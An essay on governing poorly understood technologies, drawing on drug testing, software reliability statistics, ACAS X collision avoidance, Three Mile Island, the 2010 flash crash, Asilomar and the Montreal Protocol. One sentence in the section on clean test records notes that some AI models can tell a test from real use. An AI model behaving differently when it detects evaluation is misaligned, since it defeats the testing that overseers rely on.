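In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) worries mostly about what happens when people combine many answers that nobody can explain. He accepts that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But each new drug might react badly with any other. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and nobody can run that many trials. People discover many of the bad combinations after the drugs are on sale.

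Knowing a little about mechanisms can make this problem much smaller. In the early 1990s doctors found that terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who were also taking certain antifungal drugs or antibiotics, which blocked the liver enzyme that breaks down terfenadine. About half a dozen enzymes break down most medicines, so companies now check how each new drug affects them. For a thousand drugs, that is about 6,000 laboratory tests instead of half a million trials of pairs. Companies need to know how the body disposes of a drug to do this, but not how the drug treats the disease.

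Simple parts can also go wrong in combination. Zittrain describes two Amazon sellers who used programs to set their prices for a book about flies in 2011. Each day, one program set its price at 99.83% of the other seller's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Testing either program alone would have shown nothing wrong, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. At that rate, a book that started at $50 would take 44 rounds to pass $1.7 million, roughly what the sellers were asking when a biologist noticed.

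Zittrain also worries about unusual inputs. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and Google's image recogniser labelled it guacamole with full confidence. The recogniser was very accurate on ordinary photographs, but people who want to fool a system can search for the rare inputs that a random test would almost never include.

Zittrain wants a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and wants companies to deposit important data and algorithms where researchers can study them. London's proposals are compatible with this. The main difference is that London considers one system doing one task, while Zittrain considers thousands of systems that affect one another.

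### Three divided by n

Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in a proportion p of patients. The chance that n patients in a row escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 patients without a reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the true rate is just below that limit and a million people take the drug, nearly a thousand of them will have the reaction. This is why regulators continue to collect reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

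Aviation authorities generally want a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is over 340,000 years for a single copy of the system. The world's airliners fly about 60 million hours a year. If all of them carried the system, the test would still take about 50 years, and passengers would be exposed to the risk of failure throughout.

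*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, showed that the obvious shortcuts don't help. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a typical requirement for aircraft, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

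Another shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together in about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Someone might hope to do better with more careful teams, but checking that their versions almost never fail together would take just as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

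Butler and Finelli expected disasters to become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and checked such software. Airliners now carry far more software than in 1993, yet their fatal accident rate has fallen a long way. This does not refute Butler and Finelli's statistical argument, which was about what testing can prove, not how reliable the software is. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the computer scientist Littlewood likewise calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

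Aviation regulators therefore rely on more than counting failures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how developers must connect each function to a written requirement, test whether the software meets it, and check what happens when sensors fail or inputs make no sense. These steps don't protect against a bad requirement. Software on the Boeing 737 Max could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor, much as its designers had specified, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

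### What a clean record assumes

The 3/n rule works only if future use resembles the test, the trials are independent and the thing tested doesn't change. Other black-box tests depend on much the same assumptions.

The Board of Longitude tested H4 on a voyage across the Atlantic because navigators would use it at sea. Making a test resemble real use is much harder when the thing being tested can tell the two apart, as some AI models can.

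Test results that have something in common provide less evidence than the same number of independent results. Suppose the 3,000 patients came from 30 hospitals, with 100 in each, and that patients in the same hospital tended to have slightly similar results, with a correlation of 0.05. A standard correction divides the number of patients by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. The trial then provides only as much evidence as about 500 independent patients would, and the upper limit on the rate of reactions rises from one in 1,000 to about six in 1,000.

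A product can also change after people have tested it. Doctors had used the blood thinner heparin for about seventy years when, in early 2008, American patients began to have severe and sometimes fatal reactions to it. Somebody in the supply chain in China had added a cheaper substance that also slows clotting, so the contaminated batches passed the standard tests. To identify the substance, chemists had to examine the structure of its molecules, but they didn't need a new theory of how heparin works.

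### A table that nobody wrote by hand

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, assuming that pilots would follow its instructions. Over Überlingen in Germany in July 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but they descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. They hit an aircraft whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend, and 71 people died. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew wasn't complying and telling the second to climb.

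Kochenderfer and his co-authors were developing a replacement, ACAS X, in which a computer works out what to advise. Engineers give it a statistical model of how aircraft move and how quickly pilots respond. They also give it a list of costs, with a very high cost for a near-collision and small ones for alerting the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards, one step at a time. In each situation it chooses the instruction with the lowest value of

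cost of the instruction + average cost of the situations that may follow

For example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 10 for an alert. If doing nothing carries a 2% risk of a near-collision, its expected penalty is 20 points. If telling the crew to climb reduces the risk to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 15 points (10 for the alert and 5 for the remaining risk), so the computer enters "climb" in its table. If doing nothing carried only a 1% risk, its expected penalty would be 10 points, and no alert could do better because the alert alone adds 10.

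The real problem has up to 10 million situations, but in 2012 a desktop computer could fill in the table in about ten minutes. In flight, the system looks up an entry in the table once a second. The table takes up about 300 megabytes, so nobody can read it all, and parts of it surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For instance, when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the system sometimes delays an alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. Still, ACAS X is much easier to explain than a neural network, because an engineer can recompute any entry and see which costs and probabilities produced it.

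The developers replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters, simulated many others and added deliberately difficult cases. In the simulations, TCAS left about 9% of the collision risk that aircraft would face with no system, and ACAS X left about 5%. ACAS X gave 40% fewer alerts overall, but over a third more than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the designers had left those approaches out of the model they used to compute the table.

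The later *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared the two systems in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, ten times the three billion that nobody could fly. Simulation can cover that many hours because the computer skips those in which aircraft are not near each other. But the encounters came from a statistical model of European traffic, so the reliability of the results depends on how accurate that model is.

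Mathematicians have also tried to prove that the table's advice is safe. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one crew is told to climb. The crew responds after five seconds, pulls up with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. About 10.6 seconds after the instruction, their aircraft will be 100 feet higher, which is the usual vertical limit for a near-collision. This proves, without any trials, that the instruction is enough in every such case if it comes at least that long before the aircraft would meet.

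*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied formal methods to ACAS X in work planned with its developers. In 2015 another team proved when each ACAS X instruction is safe and found situations where the advice in the system's table conflicted with the proof. These proofs also relied on assumptions, and Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could move. They extended the proofs by treating the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions.

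The American standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020. Undated slides from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report that more than two years later, no manufacturer had applied for approval under it. The standards body EUROCAE published a revised version of its standard, *ED-256A* (2023), with changes based partly on early attempts to build the system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed allowing ACAS Xa in European airspace in *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment*.

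### Software that learns from data

Researchers have also compressed a related table for drones from about two gigabytes into neural networks of only a few megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks always behaved as intended in certain ranges of situations, and found other inputs for which they didn't. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and researchers could compare them with the original table, whereas most machine learning systems have no such table.

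The usual way of certifying aviation software doesn't work for a trained model, because developers can't trace each of its parameters to a written requirement. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to specify fully and may be sensitive to changes in the surroundings, the data or the model. It wants developers to state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor the system after it enters service. These measures are meant to make the assumptions behind black-box testing true, and to detect when they stop being true.

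The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. It warns that learning AI may get worse and become less safe than it was originally, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Test results for one version of a system that keeps learning may not apply to the next.

Europe's rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. EASA published the first in November 2025, covering AI that assists or cooperates with people, and comments closed in March. As of September, it had not published its responses to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. It plans a second proposal that will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

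The industry standard is also late. A joint committee has been working on it since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Further guidance, including a study of systems that learn by trial and error, is due in June 2027.

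## Is it enough to understand the parts when the whole behaves unpredictably?

The engineers who designed the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania knew how each of its pumps and valves worked, and physicists had understood nuclear fission for forty years. In March 1979 a valve there stuck open, and the crew turned down the emergency cooling because they concluded from their instruments that the reactor had too much water. About half of the reactor's core melted. Understanding each part of a technology may therefore not be enough to govern it if the harm comes from how the parts interact.

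### Complicated and complex systems

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a paper on AI regulation, distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. A complicated system, such as Harrison's watch, may have thousands of parts, but someone with enough time and expertise can work out from them what the whole will do. A complex system's behaviour comes from how its parts interact, so people can't discover it by studying the parts one at a time.

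Traffic is a familiar example. In 2008, Japanese physicists published an experiment in which 22 drivers went round a circular track 230 metres long, trying to keep a steady 30 km/h. Nothing blocked the road, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, and the jam moved backwards round the circle. An engineer could have examined every part of every car without learning that this would happen.

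Paz calls a complex system "different in kind, not degree", which seems too strong. Physicists have equations that reproduce traffic jams and can estimate how many cars a road will take before one forms. The difficulty is often working out the interactions in time. Engineers later explained the accident at Three Mile Island, but for more than two hours the crew didn't realise that the reactor was losing water.

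### What happened at Three Mile Island

In this type of reactor, water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. High pressure keeps the reactor's own water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam at the top, controls that pressure. The crew also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge whether the core had enough water. No instrument showed the level in the reactor vessel itself, because in normal operation the vessel was always full, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

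At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped.

1. The reactor's water heated up and its pressure rose, which opened a relief valve on the pressurizer. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down.
2. Five seconds later the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve no longer had the power that opened it, and the crew took this to mean that it had closed.
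3. After two minutes, the pressure was so low that emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons a minute. But the level in the pressurizer was rising, so the crew thought there was too much water. They soon cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.
4. After five and a half minutes, water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the system as a whole was losing water.
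5. After more than an hour, the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew turned them off to protect them, and the top of the core came out of the water.
6. At 6:22 a.m. someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. The crew didn't turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour.

Most of these decisions made sense to people who believed that the relief valve was shut. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill, because the pressure would then be hard to control. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, pressure and water level always rose and fell together in the simulator they trained on. That morning, the water level rose while the pressure fell. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The drain pipe was hot, which was a sign that the relief valve was open, but the crew ignored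 it because a small leak had already kept that pipe hot for some time.

Other investigators blamed "operator error". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency pumps running. But it traced their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room.

It also found that people in the industry already knew about the danger. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They were lucky, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions. When the valve stuck at Three Mile Island thirteen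 months later, the company still had not sent them, and the people in the control room did not understand this interaction.

### The odds of a meltdown

The US government had already tried to calculate how likely such accidents were. The Reactor Safety Study, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, appeared in October 1975. It listed the failures that might start an accident, traced what could happen next, such as whether a pump started or a valve closed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. It estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The press release added that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

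Multiplying probabilities is risky when failures share a cause. Suppose that each of two emergency pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if one failure in ten comes from something that disables both pumps, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often. At Three Mile Island, valves were shut on both emergency lines to the steam generators. Workers had closed them for a test two days earlier and may have forgotten to reopen them. The crew discovered the closed valves after eight minutes. The valves made little difference to the outcome, but they distracted the crew from the real problem.

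In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but found that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its figures, partly because nobody could quantify shared causes. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think the risk itself was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the power industry's research institute, argued that the figures were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The NRC sided with Lewis. In January 1979, ten weeks before the accident, its chairman sent Congress a statement that the commission no longer considered the study's overall estimate of risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979).

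The accident vindicated another part of the study. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do just as much damage. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from the study's own figures that the country should have expected an accident like this one, since its reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years. The study's overall odds imply only a 2% chance of a meltdown in that time, so the commission was presumably counting small leaks of the same kind, whether or not the core melted. Even if the NRC couldn't trust the overall number, it could have used the study to identify what might go wrong, but it had not done so systematically.

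Power reactors around the world have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's central estimate. This comparison is rough because the study covered only American designs and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima.

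### Why Perrow called such accidents normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of effort can make a system completely safe if it is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can upset the other. A system is tightly coupled if its processes run quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before people can contain it.

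| | Simple interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear and chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Perrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every part of a system, including the people in it, sometimes fails.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that mislead the operators.
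3. In a tightly coupled system, the damage spreads before the operators can work out what is happening.
4. So a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that its safeguards don't stop.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The crew could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow concluded that governments should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems where they could kill hundreds of people at once.

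The argument is sound, but "eventually" could mean once in ten years or once in a million, and a government deciding whether to allow reactors needs to know which. Perrow also accepts that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes, so better management might have prevented some of the worst cases. Even Three Mile Island fits the theory less well than it seems to. Perrow says the designers had not imagined that steam could produce such misleading readings, but an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had analysed rising water with falling pressure more than a year before the accident. The accident is better evidence for the more modest claim that a large industry receives so many warnings it may not act on the one that matters.

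### Organisations that rarely fail

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow: American air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and a Californian electricity company with a nuclear plant. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* describes a 1991 paper in which La Porte and Paula Consolini argued that these organisations were far more reliable than organisation theory predicted.

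On a carrier, aircraft land every minute or so, close to fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are young and new. The researchers found that even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and that officers praised people who reported their own mistakes. When something went wrong, decisions passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the problem. Carriers seem to switch between centralised and decentralised control, which partly answers a dilemma that Perrow had raised. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, but often only the people nearest to an unexpected fault can understand it, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once.

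The Berkeley group chose organisations that were already reliable, so it couldn't tell whether less reliable ones had the same habits. A navy can also pay for constant practice, while a power company may be under pressure to cut costs. Sagan compared the two theories using his records of nuclear near-accidents and sided with Perrow. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier nevertheless credits the group with reviving the study of hazardous organisations by watching them in normal operation.

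The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since an accident can be unavoidable in the long run and still be very rare. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown, which counts against Perrow's expectation that nuclear accidents would increase. But that record is still too short to show how rare meltdowns are. By the 3/n rule, it shows only that each reactor's yearly risk is probably below one in 1,300. At that limit, a fleet of about 95 reactors would still have a meltdown every 14 years on average.

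### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets are also complex because traders react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the market regulators CFTC and SEC, describes a shortage of buyers, first in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, and then in individual shares.

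At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Every minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This was meant to keep the sale small compared with the market, but high trading volume doesn't always mean that there are many willing buyers. Suppose high-speed traders buy a contract from the program and pass it among themselves ten times in a minute. The program counts ten more trades and sells 0.9 of a contract more in the next minute. If they pass each contract on twelve times, it sells 1.08 more for every contract it sold, so its own sales make it sell faster and faster. Trading probably never reached that point, but the sale took only about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours.

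*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before. The traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb the sale. The fastest of them followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. Anyone inspecting their programs for a fault that appeared only that afternoon would probably have found nothing, as with the two Amazon sellers' pricing programs.

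By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic sell orders would move the price by more than a set amount (6 index points for the E-mini). Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange restarted trading with an auction. The price steadied and began to rise.

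Many individual shares kept falling, and over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told officials that its trading pause had helped the futures recover and that the stock market had nothing like it. CME had an interest in saying so, and one recovery can't show that buyers wouldn't have returned anyway, but the timing gives its claim some support.

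People were still arguing about the cause years later. In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who had placed thousands of orders that he planned to cancel, as Encyclopedia.pub recounts. But regulators acted while investigators were still at work. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to give markets time to recover. In June 2010, more than three months before the agencies published their full explanation, exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

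### When automatic stops and barriers fail

An automatic stop can work without a theory of what has gone wrong, as long as it has a warning sign it can measure and a safe state to switch to. The rules that halt the whole American stock market when prices fall 7% were triggered four times in March 2020, though nobody had designed them for a pandemic.

A stop can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 automatic pauses interrupted American trading, and with many shares not trading, people couldn't tell what the funds that held them were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the markets closed, and the government dropped it within a week. Some events also happen too fast for people to step in. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty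 software, while its staff were still looking for the problem.

People can undo some of the damage from a market crash. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Nobody can reverse a nuclear meltdown, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Three Mile Island, the automatic shutdown worked, but the radioactive material in the core kept producing heat, at first about 6% as much as before.

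Another layer of defence, the thick-walled containment building around the reactor, protected the public. The plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that even a large leak would not produce much hydrogen for weeks. Within ten hours there was enough to burn or explode inside the building, but the building held. Some radioactive gas escaped through other parts of the plant, but only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine got out, while about 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. People in the surrounding area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

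Layers of protection work only if the same event can't disable several of them. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. The plant's owner had calculated three years earlier that a wave that high was possible, but hadn't raised the defences. Its engineers needed to know that an earthquake could knock out both power supplies, but they didn't need to predict the earthquake itself.

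## Should governments act before they understand, or wait?

The owner of the Fukushima plant responded to its tsunami calculation by asking for more research, which engineers were still doing when the wave arrived. Waiting was a disastrous mistake there, but companies and governments can't act on every warning, and many turn out to be wrong. The choice is harder with a new technology because there are no past accidents to learn from.

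### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about the harm it will do to justify the change. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, when a chemist worked out in the early 1950s how car exhaust caused smog in Los Angeles, people had already built the city around the car.

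Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, which meant keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to fix. He distrusted very large projects that take years to build and need their own infrastructure.

Being able to correct a decision usually requires giving something up. Suppose a country can build one large power station for $10 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for $1.2 billion each. If it needs all the power, the small stations cost $2 billion more. If demand is low and it can stop after four, it spends only $4.8 billion. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is above about 28%.

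Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, questions the first half of the dilemma because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what burning fuel produces. Parson finds that the hardest environmental disputes of the past half-century were mostly about newly discovered kinds of harm, often from products that people had used for years.

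### The precautionary principle

Jonas wanted people to give forecasts of harm priority over forecasts of benefit. Diplomats and environmentalists have written a similar idea, the precautionary principle, into international declarations in weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration of 1992 has a weak form, under which governments may not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) has a strong form, which says that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Other strong versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove that it is safe.

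The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak form but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples is a limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved more than 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But spending on regulation can leave people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. One study he cites estimates one extra death for every $15 million spent, which would mean about 13 deaths a year from the arsenic limit. Other estimates imply anything from four to 29. Sunstein doesn't endorse any of these figures, but an official who had to avoid every possible risk to life could neither adopt nor reject the limit.

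This is a good objection to the principle as a rule for all risks at once, but a weaker one to a law that applies the principle to one activity and specifies what evidence is enough. American drug companies, for example, have to prove that their products work, but they can do so by running trials. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that putting the burden of proof on companies makes them research the risks. But the makers of leaded petrol paid for research too, so somebody independent also has to judge the results.

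Sunstein's objection still applies to medicines in one respect, because patients can die while they wait for a drug that works. And a company could never meet the World Charter's standard of full understanding, which paracetamol would fail today.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people mostly become safer by taking risks. In April 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote a letter, *Trial Without Error*, defending an article in which he had argued that taking no risks is the greatest risk. He developed the argument in *Searching for Safety*. When many people try slightly different things, he argued, some are harmed, but the others learn about dangers nobody had predicted. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, explains Wildavsky's worry that central safety rules block this process.

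The mechanics who improved steamboat boilers are good evidence for Wildavsky. Each explosion was terrible, but it was obvious, and the survivors could build the next boiler differently. Trial and error works much less well when harm is slow. If a product takes L years to make people ill and its sales double every d years, then by the time the first customers fall ill, yearly sales will have grown by a factor of

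2^(L/d)

If a product takes 30 years to make people ill and its sales double every five years, people will be buying 64 times as much of it when the first illnesses appear as they did at the start.

Trial and error fails if the first error is irreversible, as a full nuclear war would be. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes act in advance to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought learning from mistakes was usually better. It is hard to know before the first trial whether a technology calls for prevention or for trial and error.

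### Containment for an unknown danger

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. One group planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and they widely complied. The experiments included giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and adding genes from animal viruses.

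In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, because they hadn't yet hurt anyone. The participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards based on a guess at its risk, but that the most worrying experiments should still wait.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to sealed rooms with airlocks. DNA from monkeys needed stricter containment than DNA from frogs, because a virus hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria. In one class of these, no more than one in 100 million could maintain the added DNA in conditions like those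 outside the laboratory. Researchers could measure this, and so limit the risk, without knowing what the added genes might do to a person.

People outside science also helped settle the matter. Issues in Science and Technology says the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, called a public hearing on the evening the guidelines came out. A local review board met twice a week that autumn, and the scientists had to explain their plans to people outside their field. In February 1977 the city passed rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

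The evidence was soon reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that most animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a gene copied straight from an animal usually wouldn't work in a bacterium. Government scientists also gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

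Parson points out that this outcome could mean either that the scientists assessed the risk well or that they took a dangerous step and were lucky. The later experiments support the first reading, at least for the laboratory strain, but nobody had those results when the work resumed.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in fridges and spray cans because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that they were nevertheless dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from much of that light:

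Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected a clear loss of ozone. Forecasts of the loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2% to 4%. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs.

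Two months later, three British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had been falling every spring and was now more than a third below its earlier level. None of the forecasts had included such a hole. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others blamed changing winds or the solar cycle.

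Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole to find its cause. The same day, instruments on one flight recorded ozone falling sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose. Other work showed that reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds were releasing the chlorine, which was why the damage was so much worse over Antarctica.

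The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol knew a good deal about ozone loss, although people often cite the treaty as an example of acting without understanding. They had a tested account of how chlorine destroys ozone, and measurements showed that CFCs were building up in the air. They deliberately based the treaty on the slow worldwide thinning of ozone that they expected, and left out the ozone hole because it was still unexplained.

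They also knew that their limits might be wrong. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little to stop chlorine from building up. But it required experts to review the science at least every four years. If the experts found the limits too weak, a two-thirds majority of members could tighten them for chemicals already listed, and the change would bind every member without a new treaty. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date forward to 1996.

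Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which is the kind of side effect Sunstein had in mind. Governments amended the treaty in 2016 to limit these gases as well. CFCs last so long that scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

The treaty worked partly because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could also sell the substitutes. It might have worked much less well for a product with thousands of makers and no replacement.

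### A warning about something nobody has made

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, in which all these molecules would be reversed. Nobody had made mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

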